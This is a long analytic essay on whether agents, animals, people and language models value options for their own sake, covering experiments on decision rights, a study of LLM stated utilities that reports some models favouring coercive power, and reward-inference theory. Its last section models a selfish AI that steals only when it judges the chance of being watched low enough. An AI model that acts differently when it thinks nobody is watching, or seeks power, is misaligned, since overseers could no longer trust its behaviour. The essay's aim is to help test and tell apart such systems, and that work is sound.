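Biased learning could produce the same switch in someone who cared only about winning. Suppose that after a free choice, a person adjusts their estimate of the target's value by 20 per cent of the error when they win but only 10 per cent when they lose. For a target that pays out 75 per cent of the time, the estimate settles at the point where the average adjustments balance:

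estimate = (0.75 × 0.2) / (0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.1) ≈ 0.857

A participant who learns without bias from forced choices will prefer the free option when the forced one pays out 85 per cent of the time, and the forced option when it pays out 95 per cent of the time. To distinguish biased learning from a drive, the experimenter could show participants the true chances and check that they believe them.

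People's preference for choice also depends on how controllable the environment is, as the title of that paper indicates. We would expect this if people had an empowerment drive. In a simulated world described in *From Curiosity to Competence* (2025), empowerment is low on slippery ice because the agent can't control where it will end up. An agent driven by curiosity may be attracted to such unpredictable places, so controllability can help to separate empowerment from curiosity. But someone with an ordinary goal, such as walking to a particular shop, also has good reason to avoid ice. To separate empowerment from ordinary goals, an experiment would have to offer something like the choice between the steady hall and the erratic hall, and none of the experiments described here did.

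### The price of a decision right

In economics, a decision right is the authority to make a particular decision, such as a manager's authority to choose a project. In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (2014), Bartling, Fehr and Herz developed a way to separate the value of the right itself from the value of what its holder can earn with it.

In their experiment, a participant could keep a decision right or delegate it to another participant. More effort from the other participant gave a better chance of a good payoff. The first participant stated the least effort for which they would delegate, and at that level keeping and delegating should be equally attractive. Each option led to a gamble with known chances and payoffs, and the first participant later valued these gambles without the decision right attached.

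Suppose someone is only just willing to delegate when delegating leads to a gamble they later value at 120 and keeping control leads to one they later value at 100. They must have valued the right to decide itself at 20, the difference between the two values. Measuring each person's own valuation of the gambles also keeps researchers from mistaking caution about risk for a desire for control.

Bartling and colleagues found that most participants valued decision rights beyond what the rights could earn them. Their experiment rules out instrumental value more thoroughly than asking people which cue they like, because participants had to give something up. Other motives could still explain the result. Participants might have enjoyed having power over someone else, or disliked depending on another person's decision. Those used to haggling might also have demanded more effort than they really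 required.

*On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights* (2020) tested the first two of these possibilities with participants in France and Japan. Neither power over another person nor independence from one explained the value that participants placed on control. This makes a social explanation less likely, at least in that experiment, but it doesn't show that people value having more options.

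An experimenter could test that more directly by changing the number of options. A right to choose between two reliably different projects gives the holder one bit of empowerment, and a right to choose among four gives two bits. If people value the right for its empowerment in bits, they should pay twice as much to choose among four, even when the extra projects pay no better than the original two. If they enjoy being the one who decides, the extra projects need not change how much they pay.

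Money also gives people options, so someone who gives it up to make one decision in a laboratory may lose more options outside the laboratory than they gain in it. An empowerment-driven person who looked far enough ahead might therefore take the money. Paying for a decision right is better evidence that people like choosing, or value control in the short term, than that they are trying to maximise their options over a lifetime.

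### Innate, learned or worked out

All these participants had years of experience of making choices. Byrnes, who disagreed with Cannell about giving up power to get other things, has suggested several ways to find out why a person likes something empowering. The liking may be an innate drive, or the person may have learned from experience that the behaviour is useful, or worked out by reasoning that it will be.

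These possibilities don't exactly match the distinction between drives and goals. For example, an animal with an innate drive to fight its siblings has an ordinary goal, like the agent that likes hall H for its wallpaper. So the first explanation covers both a general empowerment drive and a collection of more specific drives.

Byrnes looks for cases that rule out some of the explanations. Very young or simple animals can't reason about the distant future, so their behaviour must have another source. If a behaviour's benefits come only years later, an animal can't have learned about them by trial and error. Genetic differences between people can provide evidence too, as can experiments that stimulate or remove parts of the brain.

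Play-fighting is Byrnes's main example of a delayed benefit. Practice may make a young animal a better fighter as an adult, but the animal can't have experienced that benefit yet, and Byrnes doubts that baby animals plan for it. He concludes that they have an innate desire to play-fight. He also notes that rats without a cortex still play, and that species have their own signals for play, such as a dog's bow.

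Cannell replies that a general empowerment drive exists to deal with distant consequences, since an animal that likes being in control and dislikes losing it doesn't need to foresee adult fights. He describes a young dog and cat he has watched at home. At first, each was about equally likely to chase the other. The cat then learned that it nearly always ended up pinned when they wrestled, so it began to run away, or to ambush the dog from places where it could escape. Cannell finds it simpler to attribute all this to one general drive than to a separate drive for each situation.

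However, the cat's behaviour doesn't require a general drive, because a cat that dislikes being held down, or finds it painful, would also learn to run away. The cat's learning also doesn't explain why it wanted to play in the first place, which is Byrnes's question. Cannell accepts that some of the skill is probably instinctive, and that empowerment doesn't explain why the animals hold back, with the cat keeping its claws partly in and neither animal biting hard.

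Their disagreement about movement suggests a more useful test. Byrnes observes that newborn bats flap their arms and newborn humans don't, although flapping doesn't immediately help either. As with the lock-pick set, he doubts that a newborn could calculate what will be useful later. Cannell answers that the difference comes mostly from the newborns' bodies, and that an agent seeking options would flap in a bat's body and flail in a human baby's.

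Byrnes then imagines attaching an unfamiliar grasping device to a baby's hand. An innate drive to grasp with the fingers wouldn't lead the baby to use the device, whereas a general drive for control would. But he expects the baby would eventually learn to use it even without a general drive for control, through curiosity or by discovering that it was useful. An experimenter would therefore need to make the device controllable but useless for getting anything else, and keep watching after the novelty had worn off.

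Cannell and Byrnes also disagree about social status. Byrnes favours the view that people have an innate drive for it. He argues that if people wanted status only because it serves many goals, it would be odd for some to care about it much more than others. He is "pretty sure" these differences depend partly on genes, and not much on family environment or intelligence, but he gives no data for this in the exchange. He also says he knows of no brain region whose stimulation makes people feel high in status, which would have been more direct evidence.

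According to Cannell, children learn to want status. The motive that leads a baby to control its limbs also leads a child to try to influence its parents' beliefs, because those beliefs determine so much of what the child can do. He thinks genetic differences lie in the settings of this general system, such as how much weight it gives to curiosity compared with keeping options open.

If genes strengthen a person's general drive for options, that person should care more about tools, savings and freedom of movement as well as status. Interest in these other things need not rise if genes affect a separate drive for status. A study would have to measure all these desires, because showing only that the desire for status is heritable wouldn't decide between the two accounts.

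### Means and ends in what language models state

Large language models can answer questions about thousands of imagined situations. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 18 open-source models and five proprietary ones, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, which of two states of the world they would prefer. All 23 models predate the leading models of 2026. They were allowed to answer only "A" or "B", and the researchers also asked the questions with the two outcomes in the opposite order.

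They used the answers to estimate an average utility μ and a variance σ² for each outcome, according to the formula

probability of choosing x over y = Φ[(μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²)]

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the difference in utility into a probability. If the mean utility of x is 1 higher than that of y and each utility has a variance of 0.5, the model chooses x about 84 per cent of the time.

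To find out whether the models valued some things as means to others, Mazeika and colleagues wrote 20 small scenarios with two starting states and two final states. One starting state might lead to the good ending 70 per cent of the time, and the other only 20 per cent of the time. If a model values the starting states only for where they lead, their utilities should be

first starting state = 0.7 × good ending + 0.3 × bad ending

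second starting state = 0.2 × good ending + 0.8 × bad ending

With endings worth 1 and 0, the starting states should be worth 0.7 and 0.2. A model that rated the first starting state above both endings would fail the test, because no average of the endings can be higher than the better one. The researchers found the rewards for the endings that best fitted all four utilities, and called the remaining error the instrumentality loss.

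This error was substantially lower for more capable models. When the researchers replaced the realistic probabilities with unrealistic ones, the error stayed high, so adjustable rewards alone don't explain the good fit. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that language models value some outcomes instrumentally.

The test can't detect an empowerment drive, however, because the scenarios contain no actions. Each starting state leads to one ending or the other by chance, and nobody can influence which, so both starting states have zero empowerment. A model could assign them the expected utilities and still place extra value on options in a scenario that offered them.

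The utilities also come from stated preferences. A model that answers a question about an imagined state of the world doesn't have to give anything up or live with the result. It may also have learned from people's writing that things likely to lead to something good are considered good, and repeat that judgement without planning to use them. When the researchers asked other questions that the models could answer in their own words, the largest models named the outcome with the highest estimated utility more than 60 per cent of the time. But these questions were also hypothetical, such as which painting to save from a burning museum.

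Another part of the study bears more directly on whether the models value options. Mazeika and colleagues scored outcomes by how much power they would give an AI system, and compared these scores with the models' utilities. Scores for non-coercive power correlated moderately with utility, regardless of the models' capability. More capable models tended to dislike coercive power, although some still favoured it. A positive correlation is consistent with a model valuing power either for its own sake or for what it can obtain with it. As with the extra buttons on the cash machine, researchers could distinguish these explanations by offering the model power it has no use for.

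## Whether the distinction is empirical or concerns only new situations

Each test so far separates an empowerment drive from some ordinary goals, and a defender of the goal-directed explanation can usually respond by proposing a different goal. A sceptic might conclude that there was never anything to find out. The argument would go like this:

1. The evidence about an agent's motive is its behaviour in the situations that someone has observed.
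2. An empowerment drive and an ordinary goal both fit that behaviour.
3. If no evidence bears on a difference, the difference is not empirical.
4. So the difference between the drive and the goal is not empirical, or else it is only a guess about what the agent would do in new situations.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who thinks the question is empirical has to reject at least one of them.

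### Which goals count as rivals

The second premise is true of the original house if the observer has to consider that the agent might like hall H. Whether it is true of all observable behaviour depends on which goals the observer allows. If goals can only be fixed rewards for rooms, halls and the steps between them, the premise is false, because the four-layout test can refute all such goals at once. If the agent may learn what it wants after choosing a hall, its choice of hall may not be enough to show whether it values options for their own sake or for its goals, but the observer can also watch what it does inside.

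The premise holds for every possible observation only if a table listing each hall's empowerment under every arrangement of the doors counts as a goal. But calling that table a goal only restates the empowerment hypothesis, so the sceptic still has only one explanation.

*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, an essay about inferring what people want, describes a similar case in physics, a theory in which invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. No experiment could favour general relativity over the angel theory, but general relativity is still empirical because experiments could have refuted it. Likewise, an error-free agent that walked into the emptier hall would refute the empowerment hypothesis, even if that hypothesis had many equivalent versions.

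### Testing what an agent would do

The sceptic can still defend the second half of the conclusion, that a claim about motive is only a guess about new situations. Many ordinary claims are like this. A glass that has never fallen may still be fragile, which means roughly that it would break if it fell. Anyone can test this by dropping it, or another glass from the same box.

Philosophers call such properties dispositions. The claim that an agent in the original house has an empowerment drive is partly a claim about which hall it would enter if a builder moved the doors. Nobody has evidence about that until the builder moves them, but anyone can get the evidence by arranging the move. The third premise is plausible if "no evidence" means that no evidence is possible, but not if it means that nobody has done the experiment yet.

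Testing an agent is difficult because the test may change the agent. A person who has already been through three layouts may be bored by the fourth, or may have guessed what the experimenter is looking for. If the agent is a computer program, the experimenter can avoid this by running four copies from the same state, one on each layout. With people, the experimenter has to vary the order of the layouts, or compare different people and assume they are alike.

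Nobody can test every situation either. With ten rooms, each hall can open onto any of 1,023 combinations, so the two halls allow 1,046,529 layouts. The experimenter can test a random sample instead. If an agent departed from the empowerment rule in 1 per cent of layouts, a sample of 300 would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one departure.

Random sampling doesn't help with circumstances that the experimenter never varies. An agent that will value empowerment until New Year's Day and room B from then on will pass every test in December. Physical laws have the same problem, since they too have been tested only up to now. If that makes the claim about the agent a mere guess, then the claim that a glass dropped next year will break is also a guess.

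Skalse and Abate proved that guesses about new environments can be badly wrong. That is a good reason to run the test in the new environment, and running it makes sense only if the test has an answer.

### Looking inside the agent

The first premise limits the evidence to behaviour, but an observer may also be able to examine how the agent works. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) describes a case in which this would help. Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house, which beats anything he could have except four tens. She calls, which ends the hand and gives the money to whoever has the better cards.

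Alice may call because she wants the money, or because she wants Bob and hopes to flatter him by letting him win. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this hand, yet both can explain the call. If she wants the money, she has worked out from the cards that she will probably win. If she wants to lose to Bob, his confident play has led her to think he probably has the four tens.

Alice's action doesn't show which explanation is right, but her reasoning would. Armstrong and Mindermann write the two versions of Alice as short programs. One estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above a half. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below a half. An observer who could read the program would know what Alice wanted, if the variables meant what their names suggest.

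In the house, finding that an agent computes which rooms it can reach would not show that it has an empowerment drive, because an agent that wants room B also has to work out where each hall leads. The two agents use the result differently. The empowerment agent counts the rooms each hall leads to, and the agent that wants B checks which hall leads to B.

An observer who can edit the agent's internal lists can test this directly. In the original house, the list for H is A, B, C and the list for K is A. Suppose the observer changes the list for H to A, C and the list for K to B. The agent that wants B now goes to K, while the empowerment agent still goes to H. The edit has the same effect as deceiving the agent about the doors, but it doesn't require a builder.

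Even if the agent counts its options, it may value them only for its goals. If it is equally likely to want any of the rooms, having more rooms to choose from gives it a better chance of getting what it wants. A program that plays Othello may count its available moves when it can't search to the end of the game, because having more moves tends to help it win.

The observer can check whether the count still matters when the agent has better information. Near the end of an Othello game, the program can calculate which moves win, and a program whose only goal is to win will then ignore its mobility. If it valued mobility for its own sake, it would sometimes give up a win to keep more moves available. In the house, the observer can tell the agent which room it will want, then see whether the length of the lists still affects its choice.

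Brains and neural networks are harder to interpret than Alice's program because their parts aren't labelled. An observer would first have to show that some pattern of activity represents the reachable rooms, for example by checking that it changes when a door moves and stays the same when the wallpaper changes. Failing to find such a pattern would be only weak evidence that the agent doesn't represent its options, since it might represent them in a form the observer didn't recognise.

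### Summaries, dispositions and mechanisms

How much an agent's internal workings matter depends on what a claim about its motive is meant to describe. Suppose one agent counts the exits of each hall and enters the hall with more. A second agent follows a table that lists which hall to enter for every possible arrangement of the doors. Someone else compiled the table by counting exits. The two agents behave identically in every possible environment. Do they have the same motive?

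They do if a motive is only a summary of behaviour. In *True Believers*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) defends a related but more demanding view. He describes a strategy for predicting behaviour that he calls the intentional stance. One treats a system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its situation and purpose, and predicts that it will act accordingly. On his account, any system whose behaviour this strategy reliably predicts really has beliefs. He thinks whether a system has beliefs is an objective matter, although only someone who uses the strategy can see it.

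Dennett's rules for attributing desires favour the instrumental explanation by default. We start with a few basic desires, such as survival, food and comfort, and add desires for whatever the system believes to be the best means to them. A desire for options is not on his basic list, so it would normally count as derived. He says that attributing a bizarre or harmful desire takes a special story. We would need such a story for an agent that stayed in hall H forever, outside three rooms full of things it needed.

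Some summaries of this kind are better than others. Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, counts a pattern in data as real if it allows a shorter description than listing every item. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 choices between a fuller hall and an emptier one, which take 1,000 bits to record one by one. If it always enters the fuller hall, one sentence replaces the whole record. If it does so 99 per cent of the time, an efficient list of the exceptions adds about 81 bits. For the Boltzmann-rational empowerment agent described earlier, which enters the fuller hall 73 per cent of the time, the exceptions take about 840 bits, so the pattern is weak but still real by Dennett's standard.

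The essay *Grokking the Intentional Stance* concludes that, for a given observer, there is an objective fact about how well the stance models a system. *Preferences as an instinctive stance* is more sceptical, and holds that an agent's having certain preferences is "not a fact about the world" but an interpretation that someone adopts for a purpose. On either view, an empowerment drive can be attributed equally well to the agent that counts and the agent with the table, because the same description fits both.

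The dispositional view gives the same verdict on these two agents for a different reason. On this view, a claim about motive is about what the agent would do under every arrangement of the doors, including ones nobody will ever build. Suppose an agent is destroyed after spending its whole existence in the original house. A summary of what it did fits both an empowerment drive and a liking for hall H. The dispositional view holds that there was still a fact about which hall the agent would have entered if someone had moved the doors, although nobody can now find out what it was.

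On the mechanistic view, an agent values options only if something inside it represents how many it has and guides its choices accordingly. The agent that counts therefore has an empowerment drive, while the agent with the table has only a habit of following it. Dennett attributes a view of this type to the philosopher Jerry Fodor, for whom the pattern of a person's beliefs must in the end be a pattern of structures in the brain. Someone who holds this view has to say which internal differences matter, since an agent that counts doors from left to right presumably doesn't have a different motive from one that counts them from right to left.

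The difference between counting and looking up can also show in behaviour, because testing the agents in every possible environment doesn't involve changing the agents. If an experimenter tears a page out of the table, or retrains both agents for a house with an extra hall, they may no longer behave alike. An experimenter can therefore test claims of the mechanistic view by intervening on the agent.

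An agent's behaviour and the size of its program can together show something about its mechanism. Two halls of twenty rooms each allow about 1.1 trillion layouts, and a table with one bit for each layout would take up 137 gigabytes. If a one-megabyte program enters the fuller hall in every layout of a large random sample, it can't be storing the answers one by one, so it must use some rule.

This is one reason a mechanism matters even to someone who only wants to predict behaviour. According to the discussion of *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, the stance defines what we mean by an agent, but something about how the system works has to explain why our predictions would hold in unfamiliar situations. An observer who knows that an agent counts doors has a reason to expect it to keep choosing the fuller hall in a house with thirty rooms.

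### Whether simplicity can decide

When two hypotheses fit the evidence equally well, scientists often prefer the simpler one, a rule known as Occam's razor. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* distinguishes using this rule to choose between theories that agree so far but may disagree later from using it to choose between theories that will always agree.

The hypotheses "the agent values empowerment" and "the agent values empowerment until New Year's Day and room B from then on" predict the same behaviour in December. Suppose the second takes 20 more bits to state, and an observer halves a hypothesis's initial probability for every extra bit. The observer then initially considers the second about a million times less likely than the first. The agent's behaviour in January will show whether the observer was right to favour the first.

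If two hypotheses always make the same predictions, no observation can change their relative probability. An observer who starts out considering one a million times more probable, because it is simpler by the observer's measure, will still do so after any number of experiments.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a description of the hypothesis. This length depends on the choice of programming language. Changing the language changes all lengths by at most some constant, but the constant can be arbitrarily large. An empowerment drive is very short to describe in a language with a single word for channel capacity, but uncertain wants may be shorter to describe in a language with a single word for "whatever it turns out to want".

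Simplicity doesn't clearly favour either hypothesis in some of the hardest cases in the house, such as the choice between an empowerment drive and uncertain wants with Gumbel rewards. One hypothesis needs a formula with a logarithm and the other a formula with an exponential, and neither is obviously simpler. The spending test can distinguish the two hypotheses.

Researchers also disagree about whether the rule leads to the truth. The philosopher Daniel Herrmann argued that learning methods that favour the most complex hypotheses could be as efficient as those that favour simple ones. Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025) reject his argument in *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, but they describe the methods that favour simplicity as a practical basis for building algorithms, not as a proof that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true.

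### Inferring motives and decision procedures together

The tests in the house assume that the observer knows roughly how the agent turns what it wants into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann drop that assumption. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. A pair (p, R) fits the person's behaviour if p turns R into the policy the person follows.

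Their first theorem is that any reward function fits any policy, given a suitable planner. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore the reward function and produce the policy anyway. Unlike the ambiguities that Amin and Singh identified, this one may remain even after changing the units or watching the agent in more environments. It could also do great harm when someone tries to help the agent, because whatever the helper does, some reward function that fits the agent's behaviour makes the resulting loss at least half as large as the worst possible loss.

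An agent that enters the fuller hall under every arrangement of the doors could be any of the following:

| What the agent wants | How it chooses |
|---|---|
| As many exits as possible | takes the best action |
| As few exits as possible | takes the worst action |
| Nothing | follows a fixed policy regardless |
| To do what the policy prescribes | takes the action with the highest immediate reward |
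| To avoid doing what the policy prescribes | takes the action with the lowest immediate reward |

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simpler pairs doesn't eliminate the strange rows. Every pair that fits the behaviour contains enough information to produce the policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. The last three rows add only a few instructions to the policy, so they are close to the minimum. If the policy took a million bits to describe, each of these rows might take a hundred more.

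The second row reverses both the reward function and the planner, and the two reversals cancel. They take very few instructions, so an agent that loves options and chooses well is about as simple as one that hates options and chooses as badly as it can. Counting running time as well as program length doesn't remove the problem.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the description most people would give of a human being is far from the simplest. It has to specify which of the person's choices are mistakes, and by how much. In one well-known experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible account of human motives would have to describe all such biases exactly, whereas the last three rows of the table don't describe any. They acknowledge that the support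 for their conjecture is mostly qualitative.

Critics have replied that the same argument would count against using simplicity in physics, where it is useful even though one can split the history of the universe into an empty starting point and a "law" that simply lists everything that happened. The sensible account might even be the shortest way to generate a person's behaviour, in which case the strange pairs, which contain that behaviour, would be slightly longer. This reply has some force against the last three rows, but much less against the reversed pair, which is about as simple as the original regardless of which way of generating the behaviour is shortest.

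The choice between the first two rows has practical consequences, even though no behaviour could ever be evidence for one over the other. Someone who wanted to help the agent would add doors on the first reading and brick them up on the second. Readers of *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* discussed a more ordinary case, a person who drinks a lot of coffee. An assistant might supply more coffee, or might decide that the person would rather drink less and help with that. The sceptic's third premise may be true of such a pair of readings, but the difference between them would still matter.

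Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer has to add "normative assumptions" about the reward function or the planner, which observation alone can't supply. They think people already share some of these assumptions, because people constantly judge one another's motives and mistakes and often agree. They hope that a few minimal assumptions would let an observer infer the rest from enough data.

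The tests in the house need only modest assumptions. Assuming that the agent takes better actions more often than worse ones rules out the second and fifth rows. Assuming that its actions depend on what it wants rules out the third, and limiting rewards to places and the steps between them, or to the number of exits, rules out the fourth. The layouts can then distinguish an empowerment drive from a fixed goal. In practice these assumptions will hold only approximately, since Skalse and Abate think an error-free model of human decisions will never be realistic.

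Reading the agent's program, as with Alice, might replace some of these assumptions, and Armstrong and Mindermann offer it as one possible approach. But the observer still has to decide which part of the program is the reward and which is the planner, and a brain may not divide neatly into the two.

### Selfish and altruistic agents

Cannell proposed that a powerful AI system should maximise humanity's empowerment. A selfish system would maximise its own empowerment and an altruistic one would maximise other people's. He argues that we won't be able to tell them apart by their words and deeds alone, because instrumental convergence would lead both to begin by acquiring knowledge, resources and influence, which are useful for empowering anyone.

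Both of Cannell's systems value empowerment, so his question is whose options they value. The same difficulty arises as with hall H, where agents that want different rooms make the same first move. Suppose two systems each have a machine that makes keys, and care only about which doors are open after ten steps. The machine can use existing keys to make more, so both systems spend nine steps making keys. On the tenth, the selfish system opens doors for itself and the altruistic one opens doors for a person in the house.

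Cannell's claim holds only for an observer who stops watching before the tenth step. He agrees that the two systems would eventually diverge, at a time that depends on how far ahead they plan and how heavily they discount the future. He suggests that they might diverge over uploading, which means copying human minds into computers. An altruistic system would probably support it, and a selfish one probably wouldn't, regardless of what it said.

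An observer can make the two systems' behaviour diverge sooner by setting a deadline. If both systems learn that the house will close after three steps, they will have to open their doors by then. The observer can also offer a key that works only once, and only today, to open either a door for the system or a door for the person. Neither system can then justify keeping the key on the grounds that it will be more useful later. Cannell proposes putting AI systems in simulated worlds for the same purpose.

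The claim is harder to avoid if the system suspects a test. Suppose a selfish system expects to have 10 bits of empowerment and can gain one more by stealing a key from the person. If someone is watching when it steals the key, they will lock the system in a room, where it has no empowerment. Stealing is then worth 11 × (1 − q) bits on average, where q is the probability the system assigns to being watched, and leaving the key is worth 10. The system steals only if q is below 1/11, or about 9 per cent. If q is higher, it leaves the key alone, as an altruistic system would.

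A larger temptation would reveal the difference again. If the key were worth 10 extra bits, the selfish system would steal it whenever it thought the chance of being watched was below one half. But a system certain of being watched would never steal, however much the key was worth. An observer would then have to make the simulated world convincing enough to remove that certainty, or examine the system's internal workings, which Cannell also recommends.
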